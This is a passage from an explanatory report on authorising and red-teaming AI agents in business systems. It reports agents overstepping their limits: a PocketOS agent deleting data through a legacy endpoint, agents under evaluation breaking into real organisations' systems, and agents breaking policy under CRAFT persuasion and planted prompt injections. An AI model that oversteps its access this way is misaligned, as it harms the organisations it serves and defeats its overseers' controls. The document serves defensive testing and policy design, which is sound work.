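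Some differences between routes are reasonable. Developers create and delete test databases all day, and a two-day wait before each deletion would use storage for no benefit. The owner has to decide which differences are deliberate, and can apply the wait only to live data. Where a safeguard is missing by accident, the best repair is usually to move it into the service behind all the routes. For example, the payment system could hold every refund overnight and refuse any without a manager's approval for that order and amount. The owner can close any route that nobody uses any more.

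Software can help list the routes. Yan built a program that sorts an agent's tools by their consequences, so that one rule against deletion covers every tool that deletes. In a simulation on 120 tools, chosen to include difficult ones, such rules failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools they should have blocked. Sending doubtful cases to a person reduced this to 11 per cent. The program relied on each tool's name, description and input format, so it could not detect effects that these did not reveal.

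Old routes are especially easy to overlook, and Abdelwahab describes the endpoint that the PocketOS agent used as "legacy". The owner can look for unlisted routes by checking whether every payment and deletion in a day's records matches a request on a listed route. If an invoice has disappeared and no listed route has a request to delete it, something deleted it through an unlisted route.

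## Adversarial review by people and by agents

Comparing routes reveals missing safeguards only for actions that somebody has listed. In an adversarial review, also called red-teaming, people or agents have the policy owner's consent to deliberately try to reach results that the owner would refuse. The reviewers explore a working copy of the system, so they may find a tool, a credential or a combination of steps that nobody had listed.

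### A review from start to finish

The owner first lists the results that must never occur. For the finance agent, these might be that it learns a salary, or that unapproved refunds on one order total more than $500. A program should be able to detect each result afterwards. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use business software, checks for forbidden actions, forbidden values in permitted actions, and changes to protected data. The salary rule needs a different check, because reading a salary changes no data. If every invented employee has an unusual salary, such as $61,437.19, a program can search the agent's files, messages and tool results for those numbers.

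Administrators then copy the system and fill it with invented customers, salaries and payments. They have to copy the permissions exactly, including old exceptions and forgotten groups, because tidying them would remove the gaps the review is meant to find. The test agents should use the same product and model as the live ones, since results in the benchmarks of overeager agents differed greatly between combinations of product and model.

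Testers give the agents ordinary work, ideally taken from real requests, such as clearing the refund backlog or reporting staff costs by department. They add obstacles that occur in normal work, like an expired credential or an absent approver. If they change one thing at a time, they can tell which obstacle led the agent to take a different route. Software can produce many of the variations. For SNARE, Qu and colleagues combined ready-made workflows, temptations, files and statements of consent into about 21,600 candidate scenarios. Removing near-duplicates left 3,914, and automatic checks, including whether a cautious agent could finish the task, reduced these to 1,000.

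Every run needs a record that the agent can't alter, containing the tool calls, the decision at each enforcement point, and the data before and after. Runs that fail for technical reasons need their own category. According to *Agentic Security* (2026), most testing programs silently count an attempt they can't score as a failed attack. If 50 of 100 runs crash and the agent breaks a rule in 10 of the others, the rate among completed runs is 20 per cent, but such a program would report 10 per cent. The first draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of 400 runs, confused the models' behaviour with their providers' capacity errors, and the researchers had to reclassify the runs.

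Finally, the policy's owner judges the surprising paths. A program can flag results that the owner has already forbidden, but agents will also reach results that nobody thought to forbid. Reviewers can find paths for the owner to judge by comparing each one with a year of employees' logs and keeping those that combine tools or accounts in a way that doesn't appear there.

The owner needs to see the whole path and its result, along with any facts the agent may have lacked. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agents without the facts they needed to apply the policy broke it in 54 to 59 of 60 risky cases, depending on the model. Suppose the finance agent emails an invoice export to the company's outside accountant. The email looks harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know that the accountant's contract ended last month. If the owner would refuse the result, that refusal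 can become a new property for the solver to check. If the owner approves, the reviewers should write down why, so the same path doesn't come up again at the next review.

### Ordinary goals and hostile goals

Agents with ordinary goals find the gaps that help them do their work. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, agents broke at least one restriction in 232 of 2,640 trials on tasks that had restrictions, or 8.8 per cent. But an agent that is clearing refunds has no reason to send money to an account of its own, so it is unlikely to reveal a gap that would let it do so. Language models that play customers in a simulation can also be too agreeable. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes a "benevolence bias", in which they tend to cooperate more than real customers do.

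A hostile tester starts from the forbidden result and looks for a way to reach it. *Sapien* (2026) presents a policy engine for agents and tests its policies by giving an attacking agent the policy and a goal. The agent then looks for a permitted series of tool calls that achieves the goal. This resembles the formal search for a path, but nobody has to write down the preconditions and effects of every action first. If the agent finds no path, though, one may still exist.

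Testers who start from hostile goals tend to miss accidents, because they imagine an attacker. A tester thinking about thieves probably wouldn't have come up with the PocketOS case, where the agent was only trying to fix a credential. A review therefore needs both hostile and ordinary goals.

The choice of hostile tester also affects the result. *FraudBench* (2026), which tests banking agents against dishonest callers, doesn't use heavily safety-tuned models as the callers. Such models often refuse to play a fraudster, which would make the banking agent look safer than it is. Testers also need more than one attempt. In customer-records tasks on the *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an automated attacker that learned from its failures succeeded about 37 per cent of the time in the first round and over 85 per cent within three.

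### How well agents find missing access checks

Reviewers can also use agents to read an application's code. Many business applications have no written policy apart from the checks in their code, so a missing check is hard to classify as either a software flaw or a policy gap. If nothing checks that an invoice belongs to the person requesting it, any logged-in user can read every invoice by changing the number in the request. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) describes how a missing check at OpenReview, a site that runs peer review for conferences, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions in November 2025.

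The security company Semgrep tested two coding agents on 11 large open-source applications and checked all 445 of their reports by hand (*Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex*, 2025). Claude Code made 59 reports of missing or wrong checks on individual records, and 13 were right. Codex made five, all wrong. Semgrep calls these true positive rates of 22 and 0 per cent, and false positive rates of 78 and 100 per cent. The names are misleading because the figures are shares of the agents' reports. They don't measure how many real faults the agents missed, which Semgrep had no way to count.

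A follow-up, Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025), sorted Claude Code's reports by where the application kept its checks:

| Where the check was | Reports | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| There was none | 16 | 11 |
| In the same function or file | 6 | 3 |
| Spread over several files | 19 | 0 |
| In shared software that runs automatically | 18 | 0 |

(The correct reports here add up to 14, one more than in the first article.) The agent mostly looked at one function or file at a time, so when the check was elsewhere, it reported a fault that didn't exist. It also raised some false alarms about records anyone could read, because it didn't know that the owner had meant them to be public.

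These agents ran on Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, which are now old models. Results from 2026 are much better when something directs the agent to the right code. Duarte and colleagues collected 30 published faults in 25 applications and asked an agent to audit each application from end to end. It found three of the faults. It was allowed 200 steps but used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it judged the audit complete. The researchers then used the same model in a system that first lists every route into the application. For each route in turn, the system works out what the code should guarantee and looks for a request that would break that guarantee. It found 19 of the 30 faults, though it still reported two of those after the developers had fixed them.

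A stronger model made less difference than the list of routes. Given the same list, Claude Sonnet-5 found 22 of the 27 faults whose route was on it, and the original model found 19. Claude Sonnet-5 found none of the three routes missing from the list.

In *Suspected Until Inspected*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) made the task easier still by telling the agents which route to examine. Each agent reviewed 69 routes as they stood before and after developers repaired a fault. Both agents ran on a DeepSeek model. Averaged over the repositories, Claude Code flagged 91.9 per cent of the faulty versions and 12.3 per cent of the repaired ones. Codex flagged 97.1 and 22.9 per cent respectively. Duarte and colleagues tested different faults and models, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest current agents judge a route fairly well and are much worse at deciding which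 routes to read.

The researchers' own system, FLINT, did somewhat worse than the two agents at telling faulty versions from repaired ones, but its handling of checks that only look right is more interesting. In one application, the code checks whether a user may delete an access token, but it describes the token using the user's own details, so the check always passes. FLINT uses a language model to suggest which check protects a record, then uses ordinary program analysis to verify that the check concerns that record. It found 112 previously unknown faults in 44 of 57 popular applications, and the researchers confirmed each one on their own copy of the application using two low-privilege accounts. In 41 cases the check concerned the wrong record, and in 40 there was no check.

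FLINT also compares similar operations within an application. A Mattermost plugin checked that a comment belonged to the user before letting them edit or delete it, but not before letting them restore it after deletion. Mattermost has confirmed the fault. The same comparison could help an owner who has never written down what they would endorse, since their rules for similar actions are evidence of what they intended.

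People still have to check the reports from all these systems. Duarte and colleagues' system made an average of 77 reports per application, and a security reviewer confirmed 42 per cent of a sample. A typical run cost $44, or about 20 cents a route, so the reviewer's time is probably the larger expense. Semgrep (2026) reports that its own newer product found 59.9 per cent of the known faults in four applications, and that 57.5 per cent of the product's reports were right. Anthropic's Claude Security, running on the Mythos model, found 13.9 per cent of the faults, but 80.1 per cent of its reports were right. Semgrep's product ranked first, but Semgrep sells it and reviewed the answers itself. If Semgrep's own tool supplied many of the known faults, the comparison would favour that tool.

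### Persuading an agent to break a written rule

Some rules exist only in an agent's instructions. A customer-service agent may have a tool that can cancel any flight booking and a written policy on which bookings customers are allowed to cancel. The booking system doesn't enforce that policy, so only the agent's judgement prevents a forbidden cancellation.

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) describes CRAFT, a group of agents that IBM researchers built to test whether a customer-service agent follows its policy. CRAFT's agents read the policy, plan an approach and then talk to the customer-service agent as a customer would. To find suitable tests, the researchers gave 50 existing airline tasks to an agent without the policy and looked for actions that the policy would have forbidden. This produced 20 requests, to which they added 30 retail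 requests that the agent should refuse unless it has first verified the customer's identity. An owner can also run an agent without its policy to find out which rules only the instructions enforce.

Each request ran four times. With GPT-4o as both attacker and customer-service agent, the attacker got the forbidden action at these rates:

| Attacker | Airline, one attempt | Airline, within four | Retail, one attempt | Retail, within four |
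|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer who simply asks | 42.5% | 60.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CRAFT | 70.0% | 85.0% | 2.5% | 6.7% |

A test with an ordinary customer would have made the retail agent look perfect and the airline agent look much safer than it was. Repeated attempts helped the attacker, but less than they would have if each attempt had the same independent chance of success. If that chance were 70 per cent, at least one of four attempts would succeed over 99 per cent of the time. Some requests therefore seem much harder than others, however often the attacker tries.

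Nakash and colleagues also tested defences that changed the agent's instructions. The best one repeated the relevant part of the policy before each reply, but across the models tested, CRAFT still succeeded on more than 80 per cent of the airline requests within four attempts. The study was small and used models from 2024, and the attacker could see the whole policy.

Newer agents do better against CRAFT. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reran it, and it succeeded in 20.0 per cent of attempts against an agent without extra protection. The rate was 12.5 per cent when an existing system checked each action against the policy. It fell to 8.7 per cent with PolicyGuide's own method, which guides the agent through the whole procedure and requires evidence from the company's records where the policy depends on a fact. The method's developers ran this test themselves. Even at the lowest rate, about one attempt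 in eleven succeeds, and a customer can keep trying. *TACT-Bench* (2026) hides the policy from the simulated customer, which is closer to the position of most real customers.

If the booking system itself refused to cancel ineligible bookings, persuading the agent to cancel one wouldn't work. So the owner should reserve written instructions for rules that software can't check.

### From one requirement to many tests

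Microsoft has published two open-source tools for turning a written requirement into tests and controls. ASSERT generates test conversations from the requirement, runs them against the agent and records its tool calls. The Agent Control Specification (ACS) blocks actions that break the requirement.

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* uses an invented banking assistant as its example. The assistant must verify authorisation before it reads or changes data about any sensitive customer. ASSERT's test cases came from this requirement and varied the kind of record, the request and the pressure from the user. The tests showed that the bank's check worked well for deposit accounts but didn't cover loans, brokerage accounts or client records, which programmers had added later and never connected to the check. Because the requirement didn't mention deposits, the tests covered services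 that the author of the check had overlooked.

The repair was a single ACS rule that applies to every service and depends on a label called the risk tier. On 72 test prompts, the share with a violation fell from 8 per cent to 0. Stronger instructions to the assistant reduced it only to 6 per cent.

In the second test, users pressed the assistant by claiming authority that it couldn't verify. No label separates such requests from honest ones, so Microsoft used a language model to classify them. On 120 new cases, both the classifier and stronger instructions eliminated the violations, so a review that counted only violations would have rated them equally. But the assistant mishandled 47 per cent of the legitimate cases with stronger instructions, compared with 27 per cent with either the classifier or no added control.

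Microsoft is reporting on its own tools, and it states that the cases are synthetic and that the results are "not production prevalence". Even if the 72 prompts were a random sample of real requests, finding no violations would be consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 4 per cent. Another weakness is that the published rule treats a record with no risk tier as standard. If programmers add another service and forget the label, the rule will let the assistant read that service's sensitive records, which is much like the mistake that ASSERT originally found. Refusing to return unlabelled records would be safer.

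### Estimating what the review missed

A review may find few gaps because it was done poorly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that red teams often miss faults, particularly when they have limited access or resources. An owner can roughly estimate how many gaps remain with capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch more and see how many have marks.

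Suppose two teams review the same copy of the system without sharing notes. The first finds 20 gaps and the second finds 15, of which 10 are on both lists. The first team therefore found 10 of the second team's 15, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the gaps, its 20 gaps imply a total of 30. In general, if the teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ gaps with *m* in common, the estimate is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

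Together, the teams have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 gaps, so about five remain to be found. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from 25 to about 36.

The estimate assumes that the teams' findings are independent, meaning that a gap found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the other team. In practice, both teams find the obvious gaps and miss the obscure ones. Suppose the system has 60 gaps, but 30 of them involve a kind of reasoning that neither team can do. The teams might still find 20 and 15 gaps with 10 in common, and the estimate would still be 30. Two agents that run on the same model might also find 20 and 15, but with 14 in common. The estimate would then be about 21, the number already found, so the review would look complete.

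Different models can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that the errors of more accurate models are more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Neither study had models search for gaps in authorisation policies, so the size of the effect in that task is unknown.

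Repeated runs of one system give more direct evidence. Duarte and colleagues ran their system five times on each of eight applications. It found the known fault every time in four, never in two, and sometimes in the other two. Semgrep's undirected agent varied much more, producing 3, 6 and 11 reports in three identical runs on one application, probably because it read different parts of the code each time. Repetition can therefore help an undirected agent cover more of the code, but it helps less with an agent that already reads every route and misunderstands some of them.

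The owner should treat the estimate as a minimum and make the teams as different as possible, for example by pairing agents with people who know the business. Administrators can also plant a few gaps and see how many each team finds. Yang and colleagues did something similar by altering repaired code so that the old attack worked again. Of 31 such cases, Claude Code flagged 27 and Codex 30. Planted gaps may be easier to find than accidental ones, so a high score is less informative than a low one.

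### Keeping the test inside

A review gives capable agents goals, obstacles and wide permissions, so the review itself can do harm. In 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into the systems of real organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

The copy therefore needs credentials that work nowhere else and no connection to live systems or the internet. Stand-ins should replace outside services such as email and payments. The barrier around the copy has to be separate from the policy under review, since the agents are looking for ways past that policy, and it has to hold even if they ignore instructions to stay inside. Administrators should also rebuild the copy between runs, so that nothing one agent leaves behind helps or misleads the next. Isolation can hide some gaps, because a stand-in may lack the feature that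 creates a gap in the real service. Testers should check such features separately, with the provider's consent, instead of opening a connection for the agents.

The team also has to decide in advance when to stop. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alarm weeks before the breach became known, and Axios reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. People running a test have reasons to let it finish, and they expect to see strange behaviour. A better rule is to stop every agent automatically if any of them tries to contact an outside address or uses a credential that the test didn't issue. Somebody outside the team should then decide whether to restart. The stop should shut down the copy's machines as well as revoke tokens.

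### Defenders and attackers with the same tools

Attackers can use the same agents as defenders, and they need only one gap. Suppose the owner closes all 25 known gaps and five others remain. If an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Closing three of the remaining five would reduce that chance to 36 per cent.

The defender's main advantage is information. An outsider usually can't read a company's source code, policy or logs, or run thousands of trials on an exact copy of its system. The CRAFT experiments give some idea of how much knowing the policy helps: when Nakash and colleagues removed the agent that analysed the policy, the success rate fell from 70.0 to 55.0 per cent. The advantage is much smaller for open-source applications, since attackers can run a $44 audit on the same code. It also shrinks if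 an attacker gains control of an agent inside the company, because that agent can list its own tools and permissions.

Shared blind spots make the capture–recapture estimate too low, but they may also help the defender. An attacker who uses the same model as the defender will tend to find the same gaps, so a defender who searches first and repairs quickly can remove most of the gaps that attacker would find. This offers little protection against a person or a newer model that searches differently. The defender therefore has to repeat the review when a better model comes out, as well as when the policy changes.

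Experience with software flaws is only a partial guide to gaps in authorisation policies. *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research, cites an estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7 per cent of privately held flaws each year. When rediscovery is that rare, a defender can take some time to repair a flaw. If many people run similar agents on the same code, rediscovery will probably become more common and delay more dangerous. The survey also treats it as unsettled whether a program eventually runs out of flaws to find. One study found no clear decline in flaws in mature software, while another found a decline in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits. A company's policy may be easier to clean up because it is usually much smaller than an operating system, but every new tool or role can add gaps.

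Once a gap is found, somebody still has to close it. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) reports that the best agent repaired 79 per cent of 46 real faults, and names working out each application's intended policy as the next problem to solve. Unlike an attacker, a defender has to know what the owner intended and keep the rest of the business working. The defender often also needs a decision from a busy manager, which can delay the fix. Meta, for example, was slow to respond to the reports about WhatsApp.

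Defenders probably keep an advantage on internal policies if they review them before attackers get inside and if they act on the results within days. This is a judgement based on evidence about each side's tools, since none of these studies tested a defender against an attacker on the same system.

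## Decisions that depend on what the agent has already done

Suppose an adversarial review finds that the finance agent can read customer records and then email them to anyone. Like the reporting assistant described earlier, it needs both permissions every day, because it reads the records to check refunds and emails invoices to outside suppliers. The owner can still forbid it to send email after it has read customer records.

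### A rule about the path

The new rule is "after reading customer records, no external email for the rest of the task". Kaptein and colleagues, whose paper has the subtitle *Policies on Paths*, give such rules a general form:

π(agent, path, action, organisation) = a number from 0 to 1

The policy takes four inputs: the agent's registered identity, the path of steps it has completed, the action it proposes to take next, and the state of the organisation. The state of the organisation includes facts that no single path contains, such as what other agents have read. The policy returns the probability that the action would violate the rule. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce any decision.

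For the email rule, π is 1 if the action is an external email and the path includes a read of customer records. Otherwise it is 0.

| Step | Proposed action | Ordinary access control | π | Decision under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | email an invoice to a supplier | allow | 0 | allow |
| 2 | read a customer record | allow | 0 | allow |
| 3 | email a colleague | allow | 0 | allow |
| 4 | email an invoice to a supplier | allow | 1 | block |

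Ordinary access control is the special case in which π ignores the path. π then returns 0 if the action is on the agent's list of permitted actions and 1 if it isn't. Steps 1 and 4 are the same request from the same agent, so ordinary access control must return the same value for both.

For this rule, the system only has to store whether the agent has read a customer record, so it doesn't need to reread the whole path each time. A gateway could pass that fact to a Cedar policy with each request. Kaptein and colleagues expect most rules to need only a few such values, for example the highest sensitivity of the data read so far or whether a person has approved the task.

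Their own version of the rule is graduated. It divides the highest sensitivity the agent has touched by the maximum on the scale, so if customer records rank 3 out of 4, an external email scores 0.75. The owner then chooses the scores at which the system asks a person or blocks the action. To combine several rules, the paper calculates

1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

Ten rules that each return 0.1 give a combined score of about 0.65, so together they may block an action that none of them would block alone. The formula also treats the rules as independent, although the same fact may trigger several of them. The paper reports no experiment. It describes a product from Kyvvu, a company to which two of its authors belong, but the product's scores express how serious a concern is, and nobody has checked them against actual violations. Until somebody does, yes-or-no rules are easier to justify.

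### Permissions that only shrink

In August 2026 the network company Cloudflare published a design for rules of this kind, Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*. It starts from a template that lists what one type of task may do. When a task begins, the system keeps only the permissions that the person or service behind it also holds, and those permissions are the task's ceiling. Events that the owner declares in advance then remove permissions from the whole task. Silverlock calls this the Trust Ratchet because nothing, not even a person's approval, restores a lost permission during the task.

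In his example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night and posts a summary to the finance team's channel. Its template also lets it open support cases with the processor. When the report arrives, the system removes the agent's access to the processor and its support desk before showing the report to the model. A ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, and the system refuses. The agent can still post to the finance channel, but only a status and some totals in a fixed format, which leaves no room for the account history.

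This design lets an operator see before the task starts which permissions each event will remove. Planted text can't influence how the rule is applied, because no model takes part in the decision. The example is invented, and Silverlock reports no measurements. He acknowledges that data could still leak through an approved destination that an attacker controls, or by a route the system doesn't cover.

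### A model above fixed rules

*Beyond Zero*, Google's successor to BeyondCorp, keeps a "floor" of fixed rules and adds a reasoning system above it. Valente and Zalewski have AI prepare most of the facts in advance, such as who is working on what and how sensitive each document is, so that access decisions are quick. A slower analysis looks for patterns, such as a person opening 500 per cent more files than their colleagues. The system can allow a request, deny it or issue a challenge, such as asking for a reason, a touch of a security key or a manager's approval.

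When SalesGenie queries the confidential strategy document, the system finds that the person behind it handles accounts in one region and has no assignment that requires the document. That person must confirm that they intended the query, then get approval from the team that owns the document. If they fail these challenges and the slower analysis finds signs of data theft, the system suspends their access.

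This flexibility suits general assistants, since nobody can write a template for everything an employee might ask one to do. A challenge is also less disruptive than a refusal when the request is unusual but legitimate.

The main objection is that people can influence a model's judgement. The reasoning system uses the agent's prompts and plans, and Silverlock warns that an attacker can use the same text that steers the agent to shape the intent the system infers. The judgement is also hard to verify. An owner can use a solver to check whether a Cedar policy will ever allow a certain request, but can't get a comparable proof about a language model. The paper by Valente and Zalewski contains no measurements, and InfoQ reports that critics find such decisions harder to predict, test and audit. InfoQ also quotes Kane Narraway, a security manager at Canva, who calls the paper "aspirational" and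 notes that Google uses the system only internally and hasn't built all of it.

Valente and Zalewski concede that a fully dynamic system would be hard to verify, so they keep the fixed rules. As long as the model can only add restrictions, an attacker who fools it must still satisfy those rules. But they also expect mature versions to skip some challenges when the model rates the risk as low, and an attacker who fooled such a version could avoid a challenge. To combine the two designs, an owner could set a Cloudflare-style ceiling and let the model add challenges within it but not waive them. Silverlock also thinks the designs fit together, because a lower ceiling leaves less for the model to assess.

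AARM, a specification Errico published in February 2026, lists requirements for systems of this kind but doesn't provide an implementation. The system must keep track of what the agent has done and read, treat data of unknown sensitivity as the most sensitive kind, and sign a record of every decision. It must also be able to defer an action when facts are missing or contradictory, and deny it if the necessary facts don't arrive in time. Errico (2026) announced in *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance* that Vanta, a compliance company, had transferred the specification to an industry body.

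### How much legitimate work the rules block

Defenders of model-based decisions reply that fixed rules deny legitimate work. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurements of this in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Their system, FORGE, records which messages and tool results each action may depend on, and checks the action against written rules before it runs. They tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which some of the text the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. They ran each defence five times on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks. In every run, the software also repeated the user's request to the agent as a reminder.

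| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| A model chooses the permitted tools in advance | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, rules about where each detail came from | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| FORGE, strict rules about everything the agent has read | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The strict rules stopped nearly every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did with the reminder alone. A language model can draw on anything in its context, so software can't tell which sentence influenced an action. The strict rules therefore block consequential actions once the agent has read any untrusted text, so an agent that reads hotel reviews can't then book a hotel. The other FORGE rules check whether the user asked for the action and where details such as the recipient came from. They recovered more than half of the lost tasks and gave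 almost as much protection.

The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a newer one might resist more attacks or recover better from a refusal. Still, the results support the complaint about fixed rules and suggest that more precise rules would partly address it.

Rules can also help an agent finish its work. Palumbo and colleagues translated an airline's and a shop's written policies into rules and tested them on simulated customer-service tasks with three newer models. The average success rate rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent for the airline and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent for the shop. When FORGE refused a forbidden action, it told the agent why, so the agent could try a permitted one. The rules in these tests closely described the task, unlike a rule against all external email.

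Some wrongful denials come from mistakes in the rules themselves. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a program that analyses rules about which permissions an agent may hold together or in sequence. In a customer-service policy, the program found that no agent could ever delete a customer, because the conditions for doing so contradicted each other.

Widening a permission can block actions that the policy used to allow. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) describe a task that may delete file A once and file B once. The system holds two single-use permissions, the first for B and the second for A, and uses the first one that fits each request. If the owner widens the first to cover either file, an agent that deletes A will use up that permission and be unable to delete B, because the remaining permission covers only A. The agent could also now delete A twice, if somebody restored the file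 in between. The researchers' software checks whether a revised policy still permits every sequence of actions that the old one did. They tested it on 51 revisions they had written themselves, and it approved all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that didn't.

### Delay and parallel agents

Checking a fixed rule takes little time, even when the rule depends on the path. With 32 agents running at once, Palumbo and colleagues measured a median of 0.19 milliseconds per decision at the server and 0.72 milliseconds at the agent's program. *AgentWall* (2026), a set of simpler rules for agents on a personal computer, averaged 0.198 milliseconds over a handful of tests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) estimates that reasoning about a task's scope and history may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

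A person waiting for one agent would hardly notice a delay of 200 milliseconds. But the 200 agents in the earlier example take 1,000 actions a second, so the system would have to work on 200 decisions at once. Having a model make every decision would also take a lot of computation. In *ToolGuardian* (2026), a model needed an average of 2,748 tokens (pieces of text) of input and wrote 586 for each decision, which comes to more than three million tokens a second at this rate. The model and two sets of fixed rules all judged the same 20 scenarios correctly, so the model was no more accurate than the rules in this test. *ToolGuardian* cautions that the set was small and that the researchers designed it alongside the rules.

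An owner could save time by checking only important actions or by reusing earlier decisions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that attackers can exploit both shortcuts. In the email example, a system that reused its decision from step 1 would allow step 4.

Checks on past actions can also fail when copies of an agent work in parallel. One copy of the finance agent may read customer records just as another, working on the same task, emails a supplier. If the second copy's enforcement point has no record of the read yet, it will allow the email. An atomic update protects a total in one database, but here several enforcement points may each keep their own record of what has happened. Kaptein and colleagues say that Kyvvu's product may miss violations for this reason when many agents act at once.

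Silverlock withholds the protected data until every enforcement point has confirmed the new restrictions. This closes the gap, but one slow component can delay the task. Silverlock also stops the second copy from emailing suppliers, even if that copy never sees the records. FORGE tracks what each agent has received, so it could let that copy keep emailing, provided it records every channel between the two copies.

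### Data that crosses into a new task

A rule about the path does not take earlier paths into account. Suppose the finance agent reads customer records on Monday and saves a summary in a shared file. On Tuesday, in a new task, the agent opens the file and emails it to a supplier. Tuesday's path contains no read of customer records, so π is 0 and the email goes out.

To prevent this, the file needs a label at least as restrictive as that of the records it came from. In Silverlock's design, a task that uses protected data from the start has the matching restrictions from the start, and so does a task whose inputs nobody has classified. Only an authorised step can lower the label. The likely drawback is that labels accumulate. If every summary inherits the label of its most sensitive source, much of a company's ordinary writing may soon count as customer data, and somebody will have to decide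 what is safe to release.

An agent's memory can carry data in the same way. Palumbo and colleagues studied OpenClaw, a personal agent that people use through messaging apps, and found that shared memory could carry information to people who shouldn't have it. They added rules to block this.

The problem is harder when several people share an agent. In Silverlock's example, Alice is allowed to see revenue figures but Bob isn't. Bob asks the agent about a discussion it summarised using Alice's access. The agent can leak the figures to Bob, or it can limit itself to what both are allowed to see and become less useful to Alice. Silverlock writes that Cloudflare isn't comfortable claiming that anyone can build a complete solution today. He cites a 2026 benchmark, CI-Work, in which agents violated privacy in 15.8 to 50.9 per cent of cases in simulated office work.

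### What the logs can reveal

Testing won't find every gap, so the owner also has to look for them while agents work. As in a review, the record of their actions should come from the enforcement points, not from the agent. Silverlock recommends recording whether each action read, changed or deleted data, how much data it touched, and which task and person it served. This record will describe sensitive data, so it needs its own access rules.

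Unused permissions are the easiest thing to look for. If hundreds of successful runs never used the permission to open support cases, the owner can probably remove it from the template after checking that nobody needs it in a rare emergency.

Repeated denials are harder to interpret because they may mean that a rule blocks legitimate work, or that an agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't. Silverlock warns that "repeated denial alone proves very little", because an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine. He would consider a wider permission only if the denials coincide with failed work and both the task's definition and the owner of the data support the request. Even then, the change applies only to future tasks. The owner should also check what the agent did after each denial, since if it found another way to do what was denied, that may be a gap.

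A path that an agent takes for the first time can reveal a gap that never causes a denial. To find such paths, the comparison with past logs that reviewers use can also run continuously. A program splits each path into pairs of consecutive actions, together with the accounts that performed them, and reports any pair that is not already in the log. It would report the pair the first time the finance agent edited the export job and the payroll account then ran it. Almost everything is new in the first few days, so the owner may want to start with pairs that involve payments, deletions or outside recipients. The program will treat a gap that the agent has used since its first day as normal.

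### Trial runs

Before enforcing a new rule, the owner can run it in a mode that records each verdict without blocking anything. Kaptein and colleagues recommend this because a rule that looks reasonable on its own may stop most useful work when combined with the existing ones.

Suppose the email rule runs this way for a week and flags 300 of the finance agent's 2,000 external emails. The owner finds that 280 were replies to the customer whose record the agent had just opened, which nobody wants to block. The owner can therefore exempt emails to the address in that record, as long as the agent has read no other customer's record during the task. The system must take the address from the record, because an attacker could supply a different one in a message. Shivakumar and colleagues enforce a similar condition, allowing a report to go only to the address that a designated directory returned.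 The owner still has to examine the other 20 emails, some of which may have exploited the gap.

A trial run can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal. The agent might have asked for help, or it might have put the customer data in a shared folder that the supplier can open. The owner should therefore also enforce the rule in a test copy and give the agent the same tasks there. Every flagged email still goes out during the trial, so if one could do serious harm, the owner can require a person's approval for flagged emails from the first day and use those decisions to refine the rule.
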